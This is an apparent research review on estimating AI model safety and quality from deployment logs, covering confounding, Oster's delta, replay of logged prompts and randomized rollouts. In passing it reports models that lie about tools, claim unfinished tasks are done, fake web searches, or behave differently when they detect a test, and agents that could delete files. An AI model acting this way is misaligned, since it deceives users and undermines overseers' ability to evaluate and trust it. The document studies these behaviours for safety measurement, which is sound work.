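The same drift can create a false difference between two models. Suppose a company replaces its old model with an identical new one and compares votes collected six months apart. At 1.71 points a month, the new model would look about 10 points worse. The company can't control for calendar month in the usual way, because no month contains votes on both models. But if it had kept a third, frozen model in service throughout, and votes on that model had also become 10 points worse, it could subtract the drift.

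The subtraction assumes that the drift is the same for every model. It removes anything else that affected all the models in a given month, including harder prompts, so its success doesn't prove that the voters changed. It can also remove too much because, as the researchers note, a company may want its satisfaction figures to reflect any real growth in people's needs.

Human graders who label harmful answers could drift in a similar way, but we can't infer how fast or in which direction from the Arena votes. Mixing the same set of old answers into every batch they label would be one safeguard. The researchers suggest a similar check for votes, since a saved prompt and its answers are a stricter reference than a frozen model that keeps receiving new prompts.

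### Controls that come after the cause

Reddit Answers is an AI search tool that finds Reddit discussions, selects comments from them and writes a single answer based on those comments. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted each of 10,000 questions to it three times and compared the comments it used with those it did not use from the same discussions.

The tool was more likely to select formal comments, and an increase of one standard deviation in formality multiplied a comment's odds of selection by 1.49. It was less likely to select comments with a strong "experiential voice" (odds ratio 0.79), meaning personal accounts with many first-person pronouns and past-tense verbs.

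Goyal and colleagues were concerned that formal comments might answer the question more directly, in which case the tool could be selecting comments for relevance rather than style. They added three controls for a comment's visibility: its score relative to others in the discussion, its age, and whether it replied to the original post or to another comment. They then calculated Oster's delta to see how strong a hidden confounder like relevance would have to be to explain away the effect.

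Their main analysis used a form of logistic regression, which doesn't provide the R-squared that Oster's method needs. For this step, they subtracted each discussion's average from every variable and used linear regression. They interpreted a delta only if the linear estimate pointed in the same direction as the logistic one. The controls raised R-squared from 0.025 to 0.130, and they used the 1.3 rule to set the maximum R-squared.

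| Feature of the comment | Delta |
|---|---|
| Contains a link | 13.7 |
| Experiential voice | 6.0 |
| Directive language ("should", "must") | 5.9 |
| Length | 3.4 |
| Formality | 2.7 |
| Certainty, hedging, specific detail | below 1 |
| Toxicity | −7.6 |
| Warmth towards others | −8.4 |
| Positive emotion | none reported, because the two regressions disagreed on direction |

The estimates for certainty, hedging and specific detail failed the test, and their deltas changed sign between repeated runs. They also disappeared in an analysis of only direct replies to the original post, so Goyal and colleagues draw no conclusions from them. The results for formality and experiential voice remained in that analysis but were weaker.

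The negative deltas mean that adding the controls moved the estimates away from zero. If the hidden confounders resemble the measured ones, they have been masking part of the association. Only hidden confounders that work in the opposite direction from the measured ones could account for the whole association, and for toxicity they would have to be 7.6 times as strong as the measured ones.

As in the Arena study, the positive deltas depend on the 1.3 rule. The visibility controls added 0.105 to R-squared, but the rule allows hidden confounders to add only 0.039. If directness added as much to R-squared as the visibility controls did, the delta would be almost exactly 1 for formality and about 2.2 for experiential voice. A search tool might well weight directness as heavily as a comment's score, so the delta of 2.7 overstates how secure the formality result is.

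People vote on a comment after its author has written it. Formal comments earn higher scores, and the tool favours comments with high scores, so adjusting for score removes part of formality's effect on selection along with any confounding. By the audit's calculation, visibility accounts for 51% of the link between formality and selection. Goyal and colleagues warn that the visibility controls may be mediators or colliders, but Oster's formula treats all the change they cause in the estimate as confounding, which makes it hard to say what a delta of 2.7 measures.

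Goyal and colleagues use these checks to separate more stable patterns from fragile ones, and say that the results do not rule out hidden confounding or make the audit causal. Measuring the effect of style would require changing a comment's wording while keeping its relevance the same, which would probably mean manipulating what people read on Reddit.

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) has a similar problem in a less formal stability check. A judge model scored the quality of sales chats on several dimensions. Each additional point on one dimension was associated with 2.71 times the odds of converting the customer. Adjusting for the number of messages raised the odds ratio to 3.18, and the paper concludes that longer conversations do not explain the association.

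The increase is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. A conversation may last longer because it is good, which would make the number of messages a result of quality. Odds ratios can also rise without any confounding when an added variable predicts the outcome. With only 25 conversions, chance could easily account for the change. The paper advises caution about its fullest model, where the confidence interval for the same dimension runs from 1.68 to 19.05.

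### Estimates that passed every test

None of these studies can show how often a reassuring check is wrong, because the true effects are unknown. Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry*, used simulations to measure how often several other diagnostics are wrong. Their real data come from an online role-playing game rather than an AI system, but the records resemble a deployment log in that players chose which features to use.

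Dang and colleagues asked whether fighting other players on the first day makes someone more likely to return on the second. Of those who fought, 89% came back, compared with 65% of the rest, but those who fought had also played much more beforehand. The researchers used algorithms that search the data for plausible causal diagrams, then adjusted for the covariates each diagram indicated.

Under the main set of assumptions, all 21 runs of the algorithms gave exactly the same effect, 17.4 percentage points. The diagrams differed, but each called for adjusting for the same single covariate, whether the player had connected a cryptocurrency wallet, so every run computed the same estimate. Dang and colleagues point this out, and also try larger adjustment sets on the players who had good matches in the other group.

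| Adjustment set | Effect on returning, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | |
| Wallet | 13.9 | 8.1 to 19.8 |
| + battles against the computer | 7.5 | −0.9 to 15.8 |
| + number of sessions | 4.3 | −4.7 to 13.3 |
| + time spent on the first level | 5.6 | −3.3 to 14.4 |

These are nested confounder sets, and the estimate is clearly unstable. The wallet-only estimate did better on the other diagnostics. It passed a placebo test, in which the researchers randomly shuffled the treatment among players and found an effect close to zero. It also stayed positive in random subsamples of the data. Its E-value was 1.66, which Dang and colleagues regard as weak protection because several of the measured covariates had associations of about that strength or more.

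In the simulations, Dang and colleagues knew the true effect and counted an estimate as wrong if it missed it by more than 5 percentage points. They ran the diagram-finding algorithms 900 times in each of four scenarios and recorded which estimates passed all three checks (placebo, subsampling and E-value).

| Scenario | True effect, percentage points | Share wrong among estimates that passed everything |
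|---|---|---|
| All confounders measured | 10.1 | 10.0% |
| A measured confounder that the algorithms tend to miss | 11.6 | 98.6% |
| A hidden confounder | 10.2 | 100% |
| No effect | 0 | none passed |

With a hidden confounder, 96.7% of the runs passed every check. All of them were wrong, by an average of 13.9 points, which is larger than the effect. Larger samples made the checks more misleading. As the number of players increased from 500 to 5,000, the share of runs that passed rose from 76% to 98%, while the average error stayed near 14 points.

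It isn't surprising that these checks failed to detect the hidden confounding. Shuffling the treatment in a placebo test removes its association with everything, including the hidden confounder, so the test shows an effect near zero however strong the confounding was. A random subsample has the same confounding as the full data, so its estimate should be similar. A confounder that exaggerates the effect also raises the E-value, which makes the estimate look more robust.

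The simulations did not test nested confounder sets, so the 100% isn't an error rate for the stability check. Whether that check would have done better depends on how the hidden confounder was related to the measured covariates. If it was unrelated to them, the estimates in every column could have had much the same bias.

### Comparing users of the same version

Companies often release a new model to everyone at once, together with advertising and press coverage. If people then use the product more, it's hard to know whether the better model was the reason. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, Tribbia (2026), who works at Google, proposes comparing people who use the same version for different tasks.

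The method starts with quality ratings for each kind of task, such as coding or creative writing. Each user's "quality exposure" is the average of these ratings, weighted by how much of each task the user did during an initial period of about seven weeks. The weights then stay fixed. Otherwise, when people switched to tasks that had improved, part of the apparent effect of quality on engagement would actually be the effect of engagement on quality exposure. Finally, the analyst subtracts the average exposure for each version, leaving only differences between users of the same version.

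The central assumption is that users with the same version, subscription type and earlier engagement don't differ in any other way that affects both their mix of tasks and their later engagement. Tribbia acknowledges that this assumption would fail if, say, software engineers and creative writers had different usage trends for reasons unrelated to the model.

The ratings in Tribbia's simulated data show why this is a serious risk. Coding quality rises from 3.50 to 4.41 over three versions, and creative writing rises from 2.79 to 3.77. Take one user who spends 80% of the time on coding and 20% on writing, and another who does the reverse. The first user's exposure is 0.43 higher under the first version and 0.38 higher under the last. Because the gap hardly changes, the estimate comes mostly from comparing coders with writers, and little of it comes from the model's improvement. If coders use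 the product on more days because their jobs require it, the estimated effect of model quality may include that difference.

Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks, with a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds of being active.

| Method | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|
| Proposed method | 0.87 |
| Same idea, without adjusting for version | 0.63 |
| Same idea, with current instead of fixed task weights | 0.62 |
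| Proposed method, corrected for noise in the weights | 1.02 |

The second and third estimates agree closely, but both are almost 40% too low, for different reasons. An analyst who had only those two might have been reassured by their agreement.

The correction in the last row can move estimates further from the truth. For the length of users' sessions, it moved the estimate from 0.396 to 0.459, when the true value was 0.4. For the risk of leaving the product, it moved the estimate from −0.82 to −0.95, when the true value was −0.6. Tribbia attributes this to the type of measurement error and the form of each regression, and advises against applying the correction blindly.

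The simulation, as Tribbia describes it, has no hidden trait that links users' tasks to their engagement. It therefore shows that the method works fairly well when its central assumption is true, but it does not test that assumption. A test that shuffled exposure among users correctly found no effect, though it would also have found none if there had been hidden confounding, as with the placebo test in the game study. Tribbia has not yet applied the method to real logs.

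### How close the outcomes are to safety

A "both are bad" vote means that the user judged both answers to be poor. The answers might be dangerous, but they might also be wrong, dull or too cautious. Excluding conversations with a refusal leaves the Arena trend at 1.60 points a month, so objections to refusals explain little of the rise.

The main outcome in the Reddit audit is whether the tool uses a comment, which is a decision by the AI system. The audit treats toxicity as a possible influence on that decision. Goyal and colleagues also scored the finished answers for toxicity, a graded safety property, and found an average of 0.008, compared with 0.059 in the comments those answers quoted. But the stability analysis covers only the selection of comments. The other studies measure sales, return visits and days of use, which are even less closely related to safety because people may keep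 using a product that gives them harmful answers.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studies refusals in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Because answers are partly random, the same model will sometimes refuse a request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev uses this variation to estimate whether a refusal makes people less likely to send another message. The data allowed a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points.

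Kireyev reports four estimates for each combination. One matches prompts on a risk score alone, and another on both the score and the text, so their confounder sets are nested. Kireyev doesn't treat their agreement as evidence against hidden confounding, because all four methods assume there is none. Instead, Kireyev calculates how much a hidden confounder would have to multiply the odds of refusal between matched prompts to overturn each result, and regards a factor of 3 or more as strong.

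If the matched prompts and settings were identical, the model's random choices would determine which requests were refused, as in an experiment. But the matching also accepts similar prompts, and a small difference in wording can both trigger a refusal and reflect a more determined user. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on one set of risky prompts, refusals appeared to increase the likelihood that people continued by 8.2 points, though the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who retried the request.

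Refusal is the treatment in this study, and the outcome is what users do next. Because refusal is also a property of the answer, an analyst could instead treat it as the outcome and use the same labels to compare how often two models refuse. The risk score and the text of the prompt would then be natural variables to add in a stability check.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) measures outcomes closer to harm for 37,623 proposed code changes from five commercial coding agents and from matched human programmers. It counts "security smells", which are patterns in code that suggest a vulnerability, and finds that the agents as a group introduced fewer of them than the humans did. Projects later reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex at half the rate for human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, at 1.3 times the human rate.

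These outcomes come from real use, and a safety team might care about them. But developers choose which jobs to give each agent. If they gave Codex routine fixes and Devin larger changes, Devin could have the higher reversal rate even if the two agents were equally careful.

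## Replaying logged prompts and randomizing model choice

Researchers could settle the doubt about Codex and Devin by giving both agents copies of the same jobs. An AI operator can do this by *replaying* a log, which means running another model on the logged prompts and grading its answers. Most people who work with observational data can't make this kind of comparison. A doctor, for example, can't treat the same patient both with and without a catheter.

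In the two-model example, if both models answer the same random sample of logged prompts, each gives harmful answers 0.394% of the time, and the gap is zero. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.03 percentage points, so the operator could easily rule out the false gap of 0.39 points. The operator doesn't have to identify the harm-seekers, because both models receive the same prompts from them. As with adjustment for the full input, replay works because users can affect an answer only through the input and the choice of model.

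### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

OpenAI replays conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
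2. Have the new model write the next answer, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of new answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

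Ordinary safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they were difficult, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those in normal use. A uniform sample of real messages avoids this problem. Models also rarely identify replayed conversations as tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. GPT-5.2, asked to tell real conversations from tests, classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations.

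The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and leaves out business accounts and conversations with attachments.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether replay could predict if a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the usual tests did so in seven (54%).

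In three of the tests' six misses, no model produced extremist content on the test prompts, so the tests predicted no change. Excluding those three cases, replay was right in nine of the remaining ten and the tests in seven. When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, both methods were close to guessing, with replay right in eight of 14 cases and the tests in nine.

Replay can also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than the simplest alternative, which is to assume that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay's forecast was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, based on the probability each forecast gave to the number of incidents that actually occurred, was slightly worse.

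| Incidents per 100,000 answers | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that false statements about tools would become about three times as common. Its forecast for fabricated facts was so poor that replay would have had the better average score without this category. The largest relative error was a forecast 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

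Replay was most useful for categories with larger changes. It predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are more trustworthy than those for earlier releases, which the researchers made retrospectively. They registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release and revised them afterwards, once they had improved the simulation but before they looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected an error in the figures for the usual tests, so they don't treat replay's advantage over those tests (p = 0.047) as confirmed.

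### Errors from traffic and errors from the simulation

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation doesn't match the real product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay prompts from its own users. This gives three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

- F, the forecast, with GPT-5.4 answering prompts from GPT-5.2's users;
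- S, with GPT-5.4 answering replayed prompts from its own users;
- P, the actual rate for GPT-5.4 after release.

The overall error is then

F / P = (F / S) × (S / P).

F and S come from the same model in the same simulation, so F / S shows the effect of the change in prompts, the kind of traffic difference that confounds comparisons of logs. S and P come from the same model with the same users, so apart from chance, S / P shows only flaws in the simulation. An analyst who only reads logs doesn't face this source of error.

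The simulation's flaws caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation must therefore have lowered the rate at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because they generated answers with different software from the live product. They have since fixed this problem.

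A factor of 2.5 would still matter when comparing logs, because the false gap in the two-model example is a factor of three. Rates can also change while the model stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI's system prompt updates may have contributed. The researchers conclude that replay should probably use the most recent prompts available.

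Comparing two simulations, instead of comparing a simulation with real traffic, can reduce the simulation's effect on the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this by having both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 answer the same prompts from GPT-5.5's users. A flaw that doubles both models' rates leaves the ratio between them unchanged, but a flaw that affects only one model's behavior can still distort it.

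This comparison predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in disallowed mental health responses, with no other significant changes. The significance test would give a false alarm in about one category in ten, and OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories. The simulation's error had fallen to a median factor of 1.2, but OpenAI had changed its methods so much that it could not check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

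### Replay without access to private logs

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's conversations, but anyone can replay those in WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

Predictions from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own prompts. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked all five models on each kind of misbehaviour, the average correlation between the WildChat ranking and the real one was 0.57. These results are better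 than chance, but an evaluator who relied on them would often pick the wrong model.

The forecasts were much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other categories. They also report an average error of only 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include those six, so a few extreme misses probably dominate the first figure. Either way, WildChat is a poor source of agentic tasks, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

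Replay gives every model the same WildChat prompts, so differences between users can't confound the comparison. But the prompts may not be typical of current use. If a new model is more dangerous only when it has tools, replaying old conversations without tools would show no difference.

### When the user supplies the verdict

Replaying logged prompts and grading the new answers is enough when the outcome is a property of the answer, but not when it is the user's verdict, because no user has judged the new answers. Jin and Syrgkanis propose filling this gap with a small randomized experiment.

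Their causal graph has five variables. X is the input, A is the model, M is the answer, Y is the user's verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, and U is whatever the log doesn't record about the user, such as a taste for concise prose. U affects both the choice of model and the verdict, so the log is confounded. There is no arrow from U to M, by the full-input argument, and no direct arrow from A to Y. A user who rated an answer more highly because it came from a famous model would violate the second restriction.

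The argument needs five assumptions. The examples of failure are illustrations.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns models at random | Users switch back to their favourite model |
| Replayed answers have the same distribution as real ones, and the experiment includes answers like them | The log lacks the system prompt |
| The same user would judge the same answer in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a change of model | People rate more carefully when they know they are in a trial |
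| Hidden user traits don't affect the answer, given the input and the model | The interaction has several rounds |
| The experiment's inputs come from the population of interest | Only volunteers take part |

Let r(x, m) be the average verdict in the experiment on answer m to input x. Under these assumptions,

value of model a for input x = average of r(x, M) over the answers M that model a gives when replayed.

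Averaging this over all inputs gives the model's overall value.

When models are assigned at random, a user's traits don't affect which model answers, and they don't affect the answer in any other way. The people who judge a particular answer are therefore typical of everyone who would send that input, so their average rating is a fair score for the answer. Replaying the input shows how often each model would give that answer.

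In the earlier example of generous and strict users, who approve of 90% and 60% of the same answers, the log shows a false gap of nine points between identical models. If the models have equal traffic, 55% of all users are generous. In the experiment, approval is therefore

0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 60% = 76.5%

for either model, and the false gap disappears.

The theorem doesn't use the log's verdicts. Randomization alone would give unbiased estimates of the value of each model in the experiment. Replay makes a small experiment more informative, because every model can answer every input and each verdict helps to score similar answers.

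### What the log is still good for

Long answers almost never repeat exactly, so the analyst needs a statistical model that predicts verdicts from the text. Logged verdicts can help fit that model even though they are confounded. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six methods that use the log to different degrees.

Their main test uses 48 news articles, summaries from 20 systems, and a judge model's scores for each summary. They invented four types of reader with different priorities, then drew an artificial log and experiment from the same summaries. In most versions of the log, a reader's type influenced which system they chose. Each method had to recommend the best system for new articles. A method's *regret* is the value lost by following its recommendations instead of always choosing the best system.

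| Method | Use of the log | Regret above the best method's | Error in systems' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools it with the experiment, which sets the log's weight | 4.8% | 0.048 |
| OBS-Only | Uses the log's verdicts and ignores the experiment's | 7.9% | 0.048 |
| Grounded | Fits the log, then corrects the result with the experiment | 7.9% | not reported |
| EXP-Only | None | 8.8% | 0.084 |
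| CVCI-Residual | Fits the log, then uses both sources for the correction | 24.0% | not reported |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact summary of the text, then fits only the experiment's verdicts | 77.6% | 0.020 |

The confounded log alone led to recommendations about as good as those from the experiment. Confounding can still bias the scores without changing the recommendations, if it raises every system's score equally. A safety comparison usually needs each model's average score, and the methods rank very differently by how well they estimate it. Representation-EXP gave the worst recommendations, but its error on the averages was less than half that of the methods that learned from the log's verdicts.

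The log's verdicts helped most when the experiment was very small. With 2,000 log records and 20 experimental verdicts, EXP-Only had a regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 experimental verdicts, EXP-Only had slightly lower regret, 0.0121 against 0.0128. These differences are close to the noise in the test. EXP-Only ignores the log, so the log's size should not affect it, yet with 20 verdicts its regret was 0.0170 in runs with a small log and 0.0140 in runs with a large one.

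A second test, on software bug fixes, also produced no overall winner. Representation-EXP did slightly better than the best log-based method when the score ignored whether the fix worked, but clearly worse when the score gave that full weight (a difference in regret of 0.0415). Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomized evaluation.

Besides verdicts, the log contains realistic prompts that an operator can replay. The operator can also use the log to find rare kinds of request, replay more of them than a uniform sample would contain, and weight the results by each kind's true share of traffic.

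### Where replay fails

An operator who has stored a chatbot's notes about its users can replay them with the prompts, but users' conversations with the old model shaped those notes. After a few months with the new model, the notes might be different.

Replaying jobs on live tools is a more immediate problem, because an unreleased agent could delete files or leak data. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A model that tried to pick the real session from a pair then picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help.

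In September 2026, OpenAI reported results from another such simulation, which covered more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The original session helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, so the simulation may be least realistic where the two models differ most.

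Replay also stops after one answer. In the earlier example of harm-seekers who keep rephrasing a request, replaying first attempts would show the success rates per attempt, 5% and 20%, but not that 40% and 89% of harm-seekers eventually succeed. To estimate eventual success, the operator would also have to simulate the users. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but they were forecasting rates per answer, and an operator may care more about how many people eventually get what they want.

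Replays also can't be used to measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its current simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replays also can't show whether someone took a dangerous dose of a drug after reading an answer.

For these outcomes, the most reliable option is a *randomized rollout*, in which the operator gives the new model to a random group of users before everyone else. The operator should randomize users instead of single prompts, so that memory and habits have time to adapt to one model. If some users can switch back, the operator should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because users who switch may differ from those who don't. Facebook's experiments on ads and shared links show that a platform can run randomized experiments on a very large scale.

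Rollouts are slow to detect small changes in rare harms. If the harm rate is 0.394%, an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 percentage points would require about 250,000 independent prompts in each group, and more in practice because one person's prompts tend to be alike. A rollout also exposes real people to the new model, so it makes sense to replay prompts first to catch the more common problems.

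### Checks when nobody can randomize

An operator who can't randomize can sometimes detect hidden confounding with a *negative-control outcome*, which the treatment can't affect but the suspected confounder can. Examples are deaths outside the flu season in the vaccine studies and earnings before the job training programme.

An operator could look at the month before the new model's launch, when everyone used the old one, and group users by the model they chose later. In the two-model example, if people's intentions and amount of use didn't change between the two periods, the future users of the new model would already have a harm rate 0.39 points higher than the others. The new model can't have caused that gap, so the groups must differ in some other way. If the gap would have stayed constant without the launch, the operator could subtract it from the gap after the launch and get the correct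 estimate of zero.

This check misses people who first arrived when the new model launched, and people who became interested in harm only after hearing the rumour that the new model was easier to fool. A gap of zero is reassuring only if the hidden confounder would also affect the negative control.

The operator can also compare estimates across several *environments*, such as countries or apps. The true effect may be the same in all of them, but the bias depends on how unevenly the confounder is split between the models in each one. If the rumour spread in Brazil but not in Japan, the false gap is 0.39 points in Brazil. In Japan, harm-seekers send 6% of each model's prompts, so the gap is zero. The difference between the countries suggests hidden confounding, though the new model might really behave worse in Portuguese. Replaying prompts from both countries would show which explanation is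 right.

If the rumour spread equally in both countries, both estimates would be 0.39, and their agreement would not be evidence against hidden confounding. The test works best when people's reasons for using a model differ between environments. An app that assigns everyone the same default model would be a useful environment to add if few people change the default. When the environments are different months, frozen models can help show how much the outcome changed for reasons unrelated to the new model.

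### A proposal to calibrate the stability check

Replay could also show how far to trust the stability check on AI logs. Nobody seems to have tried this, but an operator with a good log could do it as follows:

1. Choose many outcomes that replay can settle, such as refusals or hateful content in single answers without memory or tools.
2. Before looking at any results, fix the nested confounder sets and decide how much movement counts as stable.
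3. Estimate the gap between two models from the log with each confounder set.
4. Replay a sample of the same prompts through both models, and have the same grader label the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Have each model replay its own users' prompts too, and drop outcomes for which the simulation doesn't reproduce the logged rates.
6. Compare each final log estimate with the gap from replay, and see whether the stable estimates were more accurate than the unstable ones.

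The comparison in the last step is essential. If 75% of stable estimates and 75% of unstable ones were accurate, stability would be little help in identifying accurate estimates. Some outcomes may have no confounding. In the two-model example, the log estimate would count as stable and wrong.

The same data would supply the two numbers that Oster's method has to assume, delta and the maximum R-squared. Once replay has revealed the true gap, the analyst can solve for delta, provided that adding controls changed the estimate or R-squared enough to be informative. Running each prompt many times would show how much of the variance in harmful answers the prompts can explain, which limits the maximum R-squared for any confounder that works through the prompt. Over many outcomes, the operator would learn whether a delta of 1 is a cautious assumption for its logs.

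Williams and colleagues' results allow a first comparison of real traffic with replayed prompts, though without any covariates. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, disallowed sexual content in real traffic rose from 88.7 to 110.2 per 100,000 answers. When both models answered the same replayed GPT-5.2 prompts, the rate fell from 100.3 to 92.1, a drop small enough to be chance. A change in traffic could explain the discrepancy, but so could a flaw in the simulation. A next step would be to adjust the real rates for the logged user and prompt characteristics and see whether the rise shrinks. Two models available at the same time would be better for this, because GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 and comparing them also picks up changes over time.

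Twenty outcomes from the same pair of models would give this calibration much less evidence than twenty separate comparisons, because they share the same users and the same grader. The results might also not carry over to outcomes that replay can't settle, where an operator would most need the stability check. For example, the check could work well for refusals but fail for poisonings, because a poisoner's intentions also affect what happens after the model has answered.
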